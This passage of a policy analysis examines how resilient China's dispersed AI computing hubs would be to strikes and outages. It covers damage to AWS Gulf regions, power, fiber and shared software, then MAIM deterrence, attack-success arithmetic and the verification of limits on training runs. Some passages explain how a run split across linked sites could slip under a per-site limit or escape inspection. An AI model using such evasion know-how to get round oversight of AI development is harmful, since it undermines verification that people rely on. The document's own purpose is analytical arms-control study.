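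On March 2 Amazon expected recovery to take "at least a day". By the end of April it expected several months, and 37 services in the Emirates were still disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). The damage was still causing new problems in late May, when Grafana Cloud's *Complete outage in prod-me-central-1* (2026) warned that new security certificates could not reach all the servers of its Emirati service before the old ones expired.

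Bahrain fared worse. A second zone failed there in April and took the whole region offline, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026). On September 15 Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. It was still working on the other two Emirati zones, including the one that had kept running in early March. It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

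### What carries over to training

The third Emirati zone had working machines but depended on services in the other two. A cluster of undamaged accelerators could be in the same position if its training data or management software were at a site that failed. Each hub in a cross-site run would therefore need its own copy of both.

Distant backups worked well in the Gulf, and they would be easier to arrange for a training run. To copy a 12-terabyte checkpoint to another hub every hour, a developer would need an average of

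12 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 3,600 seconds ≈ 27 Gbit/s

which is about a quarter of the capacity of a leased 100 Gbit/s line. If the first hub failed, the developer would lose an hour or two of work. Rules against sending data abroad would not prevent copying between Chinese provinces.

Replacement machines would be much harder to find for AI training in China than for Amazon's customers, who mostly needed modest numbers of ordinary servers, which Amazon had plenty of on other continents. Large groups of matching accelerators are scarce in China. However, an interrupted training run does not stop services such as banking or taxis.

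The Gulf case is a closer guide to what would happen to Chinese chatbots and other online services. Companies could move many of these to surviving sites, but this would use accelerators that an interrupted training run might need.

### Electricity

A power failure at one hub can stop a synchronous run at all of them. Data centers usually have batteries and industrial-scale generators for such cases, the Modern War Institute notes. These work well for short power cuts, but a long one requires a great deal of fuel. A cluster of 67,000 accelerators, one of six in the illustrative frontier run, would draw about 100 megawatts. Diesel generators burn roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so the cluster would use

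100,000 kilowatts × 24 hours × 0.25 liters = 600,000 liters

a day, or about 20 large tanker loads. Generators are also little help when the fault is inside the site. The loss of cooling or transformers can take a large cluster offline, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026).

The eight hubs are on at least five regional grids. For example, Guangdong and Guizhou share the southern grid, and Gansu and Ningxia share the northwestern one. Long direct-current lines carry power between regions and let operators control the flow, which makes it harder for a disturbance in one grid to spread to another.

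Regions that trade electricity can run short at the same time. In August 2022, a drought reduced hydropower in Sichuan, home of the Tianfu cluster. The province cut power to many factories, and Shanghai, which imports electricity from Sichuan, switched off the lights along its waterfront.

Using different sources of electricity reduces the risk that sites will lose power together. State television reported in October 2026 that the Horinger cluster in Inner Mongolia gets more than 85 percent of its power from green sources, thanks to local wind and sunshine, while Gui'an has plentiful hydropower. A drought in the southwest that reduced Gui'an's hydropower would not stop Horinger's wind farms.

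Planners increasingly want to manage electricity and computing together, which is the purpose of the three computing-electricity coordination zones. Xinhua does not name the zones, but it gives Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang as examples of regions that use wind and solar power for computing where it is generated. Electricity use by computing will grow by an average of more than 100 billion kilowatt-hours a year from 2026 to 2030, according to a Science and Technology Daily report carried by Xinhua. An increase of 100 billion kilowatt-hours a year equals about 11 gigawatts of continuous demand.

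The same report describes a coordination platform that opened in October 2026 in Yangzhou, Jiangsu province, and covers 24 pools of machines totaling 16,000 PFLOPS. Low prices encourage customers to run AI training and other flexible jobs when wind and solar power are plentiful, and the platform can also send some jobs west. Southern Power Grid, China Telecom and the State Power Investment Corporation are planning a larger system that would move jobs between places as wind and solar output changes. They intend to finish it by June 2027, with Guangdong and Guizhou among the main regions, Yicai reported.

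Such systems could also move work out of a region that loses power, but they suit jobs that one site can handle alone. A synchronous training run across six hubs needs electricity at all six at once, so it cannot shift to whichever hub has wind power. With low-communication training, a hub that is short of power could do fewer training steps between exchanges with the other hubs.

Coordination can also create shared risks. In its 2026 computing plan, Chongqing's government wants to draw more on Xinjiang for both electricity and computing. A serious power failure in Xinjiang could then reduce the electricity supply to data centers in Chongqing and shut down the machines in Xinjiang that might have taken over their work.

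### Fiber routes

A broken cable destroys no accelerators, and repair crews can often restore a land cable within hours or days. Its effect on a run in the meantime depends on how the developer has divided the training:

| Training method | What happens when the link between two hubs fails |
|---|---|
| Gradient exchange at every step | Both hubs stop within one step. Either can restart alone, more slowly, because it has the whole model. |
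| Different layers at each hub | Both hubs stop almost at once. Neither can restart alone without the other's layers and enough memory to hold them. |
| DiLoCo with an exchange every 500 steps | Both hubs continue until the next exchange, up to 83 minutes later in the earlier example. They can then wait or train on separately. |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | A hub that can still reach the syncer, the program that combines the updates, continues without the other one. |
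| Reinforcement learning | A hub that generates attempts can continue for a while with old parameters, but the learner receives no new attempts from it. |

It is uncertain how long two hubs could train separately before their copies of the model no longer combined well. In the worst case, the developer would keep one copy and discard the other. If two equal hubs lost their link for two days, discarding one copy would waste two days of work by half the accelerators, or one day of the whole run's progress.

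China has many cables between its hubs, so traffic can usually take another route. That route may have too little free capacity for a training run that exchanges gradients at every step, but low-communication training would fit on almost any trunk cable.

A second cable helps less if it follows the same road or railway as the first. Suppose each cable is out of service for 0.1 percent of the time, or about nine hours a year. If their faults are independent, both will be down at once for about half a minute a year. If one fault in ten affects both, perhaps because the cables cross the same bridge, that rises to about 53 minutes.

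Chongqing plans two separate routes for its high-speed connection to Xinjiang and is also exploring the use of existing optical fiber along roads and power lines. Using existing fiber would save money and could add routes quickly, but a storm that brought down a power line might also cut the data connection. Planners would need to keep at least one cable well away from the power line that supplies the data center.

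### Scheduling and monitoring software

The platforms that connect computing centers increasingly follow a common design. The plan attached to Shanghai's 2026 notice gives every regional and industry node the same six core systems. One is the customer portal, and the others manage identifiers, collect information about machines, help choose between them, monitor their operation and protect the node against intrusion. All the nodes exchange information with a single national node. MIIT's 2025 action plan also promotes common standards and new high-speed data transfer protocols.

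A mistake in a common standard could affect many nodes, even if different suppliers write the software for each one. If the national node failed, customers might have trouble finding machines or starting new jobs. Existing jobs should continue, because each data center uses its own software to run its accelerators. Similarly, in the Gulf, programs in the third zone kept running after customers could no longer start new ones.

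A data center's owner could also arrange a job directly with a customer. A frontier developer would probably reserve its clusters for months, so it would hardly need the public platforms unless it had to find a replacement site.

The gateways that link data centers to the platforms could be a more serious weakness, because a security flaw in a common gateway might expose many data centers at once. An owner could disconnect the gateway and continue its own work, but it would lose outside customers until the flaw was fixed.

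The training run also depends on coordinating software, which in Decoupled DiLoCo is a small program called the syncer. A developer using this method would want a standby copy in another hub. Without one, a syncer failure could stop the run, even though the method can cope with the loss of any training site.

### The same chips and training software

If every hub uses the same kind of accelerator, a flaw in that chip or its software affects them all, however far apart they are. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world within hours. A bad update to the software that controls Ascend processors could similarly halt a whole Chinese training run.

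A flaw that produces wrong results without stopping the machines could do more damage. When the sites combine their updates, errors from one site enter the shared model and its later checkpoints, so the developer must return to a checkpoint from before the problem began. If engineers take ten days to notice, every site could lose ten days of work.

Developers can limit these risks by installing updates at one hub first and keeping older versions of the software and the model. They could also use different makes of accelerator at different hubs. China's mixed stock is an advantage here because a fault in one maker's product would leave many accelerators unaffected, although they would all still share the same training program.

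Chinese policy is moving toward uniformity in at least some places. Chongqing wants to build a cluster of at least ten thousand accelerators that combines Chinese-made chips, networking and training software. State television describes Chinese chips as the core of the Qingyang cluster in Gansu and credits Qingyang with more than a quarter of the tokens that China's independent large models process. Chinese components protect these clusters if a foreign supplier withdraws its products or support, but if many hubs choose the same Chinese supplier, they will all be exposed to any flaws in its products.

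### The people who can run a frontier project

Developers can more easily place accelerators in eight hubs than find eight teams able to train a frontier model. *AI Sovereignty*, which presents a general model of AI competition between states, treats skilled workers as a limit on growth, alongside electricity, water and chips. A country can train more of them, but only slowly and at high cost, and a rival may try to stop it.

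Hohhot has trained more than 20,000 people for the computing industry, and many of them have stayed in the city, according to Lian. They can help run and repair data centers, but far fewer people know how to design a frontier model or diagnose a failing training run. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model lists about 200 contributors, including people who did not work on training. A project's most important experts may all work in one or two cities, even if its machines are spread across many.

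A training run could continue for a while without these experts, because software can restart it after many routine faults and local technicians can replace broken parts. It would be in trouble once the model stopped improving or errors appeared that nobody on site understood. Engineers from another company could take over, but they would need time to learn the system, and the original team might have written down only part of what it knew.

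Remote work makes it easier to spread these experts out. Chinese teams have already controlled training clusters in Southeast Asia from China, so experts for the western hubs could live in several cities. They would still need to reach the machines over a network, which makes secure backup connections and clear written procedures more important.

### What the backup rules require

China's 2017 national design code for data centers requires facilities in the highest of its three reliability classes to have two separate power supplies as well as backup power. A facility that uses diesel generators should normally store enough fuel for 12 hours, or about 300,000 liters for the 100-megawatt cluster. That would cover most faults on the local grid, but not a regional blackout in which fuel deliveries also stopped.

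Under the code, owners choose a data center's class according to the harm an outage or data loss would cause, so not every site has to meet the top class. A bank's data center needs strong protection, but the owner of a training cluster could reasonably accept occasional interruptions and rely on checkpoints. A site in a national hub may therefore have less backup power than its strategic importance would suggest.

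Chongqing's plan calls for security drills and a test range where engineers can practice defending the computing network. It also promotes local power systems and energy storage, which it presents mainly as a way to use more renewable energy and match supply with demand. These could also keep some equipment running during a grid failure if engineers designed them for that purpose. The plan calls for building the double route to Xinjiang but sets no similar requirement for Chongqing's links to the other national hubs.

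Drills and duplicate equipment would have helped Amazon's customers through a local power cut, but after the strikes many of them needed working machines in another region. Neither the design code nor Chongqing's plan requires operators to keep spare accelerators for that situation.

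## What dispersal does to deterrence and verification

*Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes that CNAS published in August 2026, assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists or is imminent and considers how the United States and China would compete over it. Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, defines AGI as AI that can match human performance on a wide variety of tasks. He does not forecast when it will arrive.

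His summary makes nine recommendations to American policymakers, and none is to attack China. The closest is to hold an exercise on the circumstances in which Washington might act to keep China from building AGI and the means it could use. He also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, tracking the inputs to AGI more closely, and opening diplomatic channels with Beijing.

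Press accounts focused on the military options that Stokes discusses in the body of the report. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" and that a state that had fallen behind could also try infiltration or cyberattack. According to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes*, from the French technology site Developpez.com, Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. The Shanghai news site Guancha reported in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) that the options include preventive strikes before China has AGI, and that Stokes told an online event that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence would justify such action.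 He is asking the government to plan for a strike but has not recommended carrying one out.

RAND, a US research organization, has run similar exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one in which a simulated national security adviser led participants through a crisis over AI. It also warns that some responses to Chinese progress could make a crisis less stable.

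Stokes divides the approach to AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is close, one has it, and both have it. He cautions that the phases could blur together if nobody can observe AGI's arrival. A project spread across hubs that also serve ordinary customers would be especially hard to assign to a phase.

### The advice to build in remote places

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes MAIM, a form of deterrence through threats of sabotage. To keep this deterrence working, the paper recommends building large data centers in remote places, as nuclear powers did with missile silos. An attack on a remote site would kill fewer people, which also makes the threat more credible. The paper also recommends that states accept inspections, so that rivals can distinguish a dangerous project from ordinary commercial work.

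The western hubs partly follow the advice on location, though for economic reasons. Zhongwei is near the edge of a desert, but Gui'an adjoins Guiyang, a city of about six million people. In Gansu and Inner Mongolia, any benefit of remoteness comes with the risk that China would mistake an attack on a hub for one on its missile silos.

Sharing a training run among these hubs would weaken the threat that the advice is meant to preserve. MAIM works best against one large, isolated site, because an attacker can destroy it without hitting a city and then confirm that it is gone. If a run uses six sites and can continue on four, remote siting still protects civilians, but the attacker can no longer count on stopping the project by destroying one or two sites.

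The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, doubts that the threat is strong enough even now. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence, including that the state making the threat must be able to carry it out. MIRI cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment program. Stuxnet was successful, but it probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have hit. Accelerators of different makes, in different places and under different operators would be harder to disable at once. Operators who noticed the attack could save many of them by turning off the power.

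MIRI expects missiles and drones to have similar trouble reaching enough of the hardware. In the war games MIRI cites, the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed both projects but did not stop them. The essay acknowledges that this is a small sample.

Hendrycks and Khoja's point about lax security at AI laboratories is a partial answer. An intruder in the developer's systems could corrupt the training program that all the hubs share, without attacking each hub separately. But MIRI notes that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier version, so this too would probably only delay training.

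### Whether dispersal makes a strike less tempting

Rivals may be less likely to attack an AI project that can survive the attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend deterring conflict over AI by making the American AI ecosystem more resilient. They draw on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The best known was the move to forces that could survive a first strike, such as missile submarines, which left each side with less to gain from striking first.

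If resilience is stabilizing for the United States, it should be for China too. In a simple model, a government attacks only if

q × p × B > C

where q is the chance that the rival's project is really dangerous, p is the chance that an attack stops it for long enough to matter, B is the value of stopping a dangerous project, and C is the expected cost of the attack, including a possible war. Dispersal is meant to lower p.

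How much dispersal protects the clusters depends on how reliable each attack is. Suppose the attacker knows the locations of all six clusters and must destroy at least five. If each attack has an independent 90 percent chance of success, the operation has an 89 percent chance, almost the same as an attack on a single site. If each attack has a 70 percent chance, the operation's chance falls to 42 percent. Dispersal by itself is therefore poor protection against an attacker with highly reliable weapons and a correct list of targets.

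The cost C is probably a stronger deterrent. The Modern War Institute considers data centers inside the United States or China protected against "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". Guancha reported that William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, warned that striking Chinese data centers would risk war between two nuclear powers. That risk would exist even if all of China's accelerators were in one data center park.

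Survivability matters more against covert sabotage, because fear of retaliation does less to prevent it. According to Wilkins, Stokes suggests that a cyberattack on an AGI project might not provoke large-scale retaliation. But distance between hubs helps least against such sabotage, since an attacker can reach many hubs through shared software.

Stokes also gives a reason to think that B is smaller than supporters of MAIM assume. He argues that AGI would not automatically make a state dominant, because the state would still have to turn it into wealth and power at an acceptable cost, which might prove unworkable. A government that agreed with him would see less reason to risk a war.

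### Pressure to act earlier, more widely or in secret

A rival that expects dispersal to make a later attack much harder might attack sooner. Suppose its intelligence agencies put the chance that a Chinese project is dangerous at 20 percent today. They expect that figure to rise to 60 percent in two years if the project continues. An attack today would have an 80 percent chance of working:

| Situation | Chance that the project is dangerous (q) | Chance that an attack works (p) | q × p |
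|---|---|---|---|
| Attack today | 20% | 80% | 0.16 |
| Attack in two years, project still concentrated | 60% | 80% | 0.48 |
| Attack in two years, project dispersed | 60% | 20% | 0.12 |

The rival does better to wait for stronger evidence before attacking if the project stays concentrated, but waiting makes the attack less worthwhile if the project will be dispersed.

The effect depends on how much the rival thinks an attack would harm its own interests. If it puts C at 30 percent of B, it would attack a concentrated project in two years but would not attack a dispersed one. If it puts C at 10 percent of B, dispersal brings the attack forward to today, when there is an 80 percent chance that the target is harmless. China could reduce the risk of an early attack by dispersing before anyone suspects a dangerous project, but it would then look as if it were preparing for such a project.

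A rival could also widen the attack to energy infrastructure, which Delaney's restatement of the case for MAIM includes among the targets. For the hubs, this might mean striking power lines and substations that also serve cities, which would undo much of the humanitarian benefit of building the hubs in remote areas.

MIRI sees a more general pressure to widen the threat. A state that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance may try to build it even if the attempt could end in a delay. To deter it, a rival might have to threaten things unrelated to AI. Deterrence would then shift from denial, which makes a project likely to fail, to punishment, which makes the whole country suffer for it. MIRI considers punishment far more likely to lead to uncontrolled escalation.

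Covert preparation is the third possibility. Breaking into the systems of several hubs takes time, so a rival would have to start long before it knew whether it wanted to use the access. *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks* (Feng, 2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian has already accused the US National Security Agency of attacking China's National Time Service Center and preparing to disrupt it. Lin was responding to an American announcement about Chinese state-sponsored hackers and did not mention AI data centers. But if Chinese engineers found American software hidden in several hubs, they would have trouble telling whether it was there to spy, to prepare an attack or to begin one.

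### Knowing when a project has stopped

AI Frontiers' criticism of MAIM is that it is hard to tell whether a rival's project is dangerous. After an attack, it could be just as hard to tell whether the project has ended. If strikes destroyed four of six clusters, the other two might be continuing the run at a third of its former speed or answering chatbot users, and satellite images would probably look the same either way. Another hub could also hold a checkpoint and resume the run months later.

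This uncertainty weakens the threat as well as the attack. A threat gives a government a reason to stop only if stopping makes it safer. MIRI points out that a gradual sequence of attacks, from small covert ones to large open ones, gives the other side a chance to back down. Chinese leaders who backed down would have to convince the attacker that they had done so. If they could not, the attacks might continue, and the leaders would have little to gain by giving up the project.

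Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that ambiguity in the period before AGI raises the risk of miscalculation. The national computing network could add to that ambiguity, because moving large jobs between distant hubs is part of its normal operation. A developer that moved a commercial job for cheaper electricity could appear to be hiding a frontier training run.

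Inspections could reduce these doubts. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when a rival has crossed the red line but can get them only by making a credible threat about that line. To avoid this circularity, a state would have to threaten things that have no clear link to dangerous AI, which MIRI compares to blackmail, or negotiate inspections before a crisis.

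### Chinese responses

Published Chinese responses to Stokes's proposal object to the threat itself and do not discuss whether the hubs could survive an attack. Guancha acknowledges that a think tank report is not American policy but argues that openly discussing such strikes poisons the atmosphere. It describes the data centers as civilian infrastructure and AGI as a hypothetical technology, and argues that competition in technology is no reason for war. Peng Jiahao of the Shanghai AI Research Institute took the proposal as a sign of American anxiety, according to Kankan News' *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026).

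Guancha's objection to attacking civilian sites because of what they might do later is serious, and Hartung makes it too. Stokes's own findings give it some support. He writes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that China's AI community does not treat it as a guiding aim the way Silicon Valley does. An American attack meant to stop a Chinese bid for AGI could therefore hit a project with different aims.

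The foreign ministry has spoken more generally about AI rivalry. In August 2026 Lin rejected "camp-based confrontation" and asked all sides to respect every country's digital sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). He was commenting on a plan by the United States to keep members of its AI partnership out of rival groups.

Some Chinese scholars favor talks with Washington on shared dangers. An essay from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing calls for AI safety to become an important topic in high-level talks between the two countries. It argues that no country can manage the most serious risks alone, including those from AI-enabled cyber operations, biological research and autonomous military systems.

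Military scholars are also studying AGI's effect on warfare. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University wrote about it in the armed forces' newspaper, according to *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*. Hu was the chief designer of the Chinese military's first large computer wargaming system, so China has the expertise to run an exercise like the one Stokes proposes, but from its own perspective.

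### What an agreement could verify

The leaders of the two countries discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. If those talks produced a limit on the size of training runs, outside estimates alone would be far too imprecise to check compliance. ChinaTalk's 90 percent range for Chinese-controlled computing power is three million H100-equivalents wide, about ten times the number needed to complete the illustrative run of 10²⁷ operations in 100 days.

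China could supply much better information itself. The monitoring platform at the Pengcheng Laboratory already covers about two-thirds of the country's AI computing power, and officials could use its records to draw up a declaration of sites far faster than a state starting from nothing. But the third it does not cover comes to about 735 EFLOPS, enough for two training runs of 290 EFLOPS each if the chips matched.

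MIRI proposes moving red lines to an earlier stage that is easier to monitor, such as the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. A limit on concentration would have to treat any group of sites that can work together as a single site, as the US remote-access rule does with "linked data centers". Otherwise, if the limit were 100 EFLOPS per site, a developer could use three sites of 97 EFLOPS each and still complete the illustrative run in about 100 days.

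Limiting the capacity of the links would not solve the problem. It could prevent the standard method, but hubs that exchange a trillion-parameter model every 500 steps need an average of only

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 5,000 seconds = 3.2 Gbit/s

or 0.8 Gbit/s with 4-bit compression. A limit below that would cripple an ordinary cloud data center. Inspectors would have to know what the sites were sending each other, and not only how much.

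Checks on the accelerators themselves could work at any distance. Suppose every registered accelerator kept a secure record of its recent work and inspectors could check a random sample from the whole country. If a share f of the accelerators took part in a forbidden run, the chance that s checks would find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ˢ

The illustrative run would use about 400,000 of China's roughly 4.7 million accelerators (f = 8.5 percent), so 34 checks would have a 95 percent chance of detecting it. The result is the same whether the run uses one hub or eight. But current accelerators don't keep such records, and the calculation covers only registered chips.

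An agreement would therefore need several kinds of access, and each would reveal more than the inspectors wanted to know:

| What inspectors need to establish | Access needed | What else it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| How many accelerators each declared site has | Owners' records and visits to check serial numbers | The location and value of possible targets |
| Whether there are undeclared accelerators | Factory, import and sales records, and visits to suspicious buildings | Chinese chip production and smuggling routes |
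| Whether sites are training a model together | Traffic records and the software that sends the data | Customers' activities and the layout of the network |
| What a cluster is computing | Records from the chips and parts of the training program | Trade secrets and any military work |

A complete stop would be easier to prove than permitted use. If owners switched off a cluster, inspectors could read its electricity meters, and satellites might detect that its cooling equipment had stopped giving off heat. But a checkpoint fits on a handful of disks, and no inspector could be sure that every copy was gone, so monitoring would have to continue for as long as the limit did.

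### Why Beijing might refuse

A complete declaration would also give a rival a list of targets. Political scientists call this the trade-off between transparency and security, because the information that proves compliance can also help a rival attack. The risk is especially high for a dispersed project, because secrecy about which sites it uses is a large part of its protection. Disclosure would add less risk for the biggest parks. Brookings describes data centers as costly to conceal, so American intelligence agencies probably already know where those parks are.

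Chip records would be at least as sensitive. The United States could use them to learn where its export controls are failing and how many accelerators Huawei can make. Owners of smuggled chips would have good reason to leave them off the register. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled computing power is large enough to hide four training runs of the illustrative size.

Beijing would also worry that hackers could break in through the inspectors' monitoring devices, which would be in every hub. The foreign ministry already accuses the United States of planting tools for future attacks. Chinese engineers could reduce the risk by examining the devices first and allowing them to send only a short result. *Superintelligence Strategy* includes a similar idea, in which an AI inspector examines code on site and reports only whether the project follows the rules. Both governments would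 then have to trust that nobody had tampered with the inspector.

Even a perfectly private inspection would not change the imbalance in computing power between the two countries. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. Chinese leaders could see a freeze at current levels as a way to make the American lead permanent. An equal limit on the size of the largest training run would be easier for them to accept, since it would initially restrict American companies more.

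China could also give the United States a sealed digital list of its sites, with each entry locked separately. Inspectors would choose entries at random, and Chinese officials would unlock only those, so most locations would stay secret. The seal would prevent anyone from changing the list after the choice. To detect sites missing from the list, inspectors would still need the right to visit places they had found by other means.

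The United States would have to offer similar access in return. It has no public equivalent of the Pengcheng platform, so its government would first have to collect information that American companies now treat as confidential.
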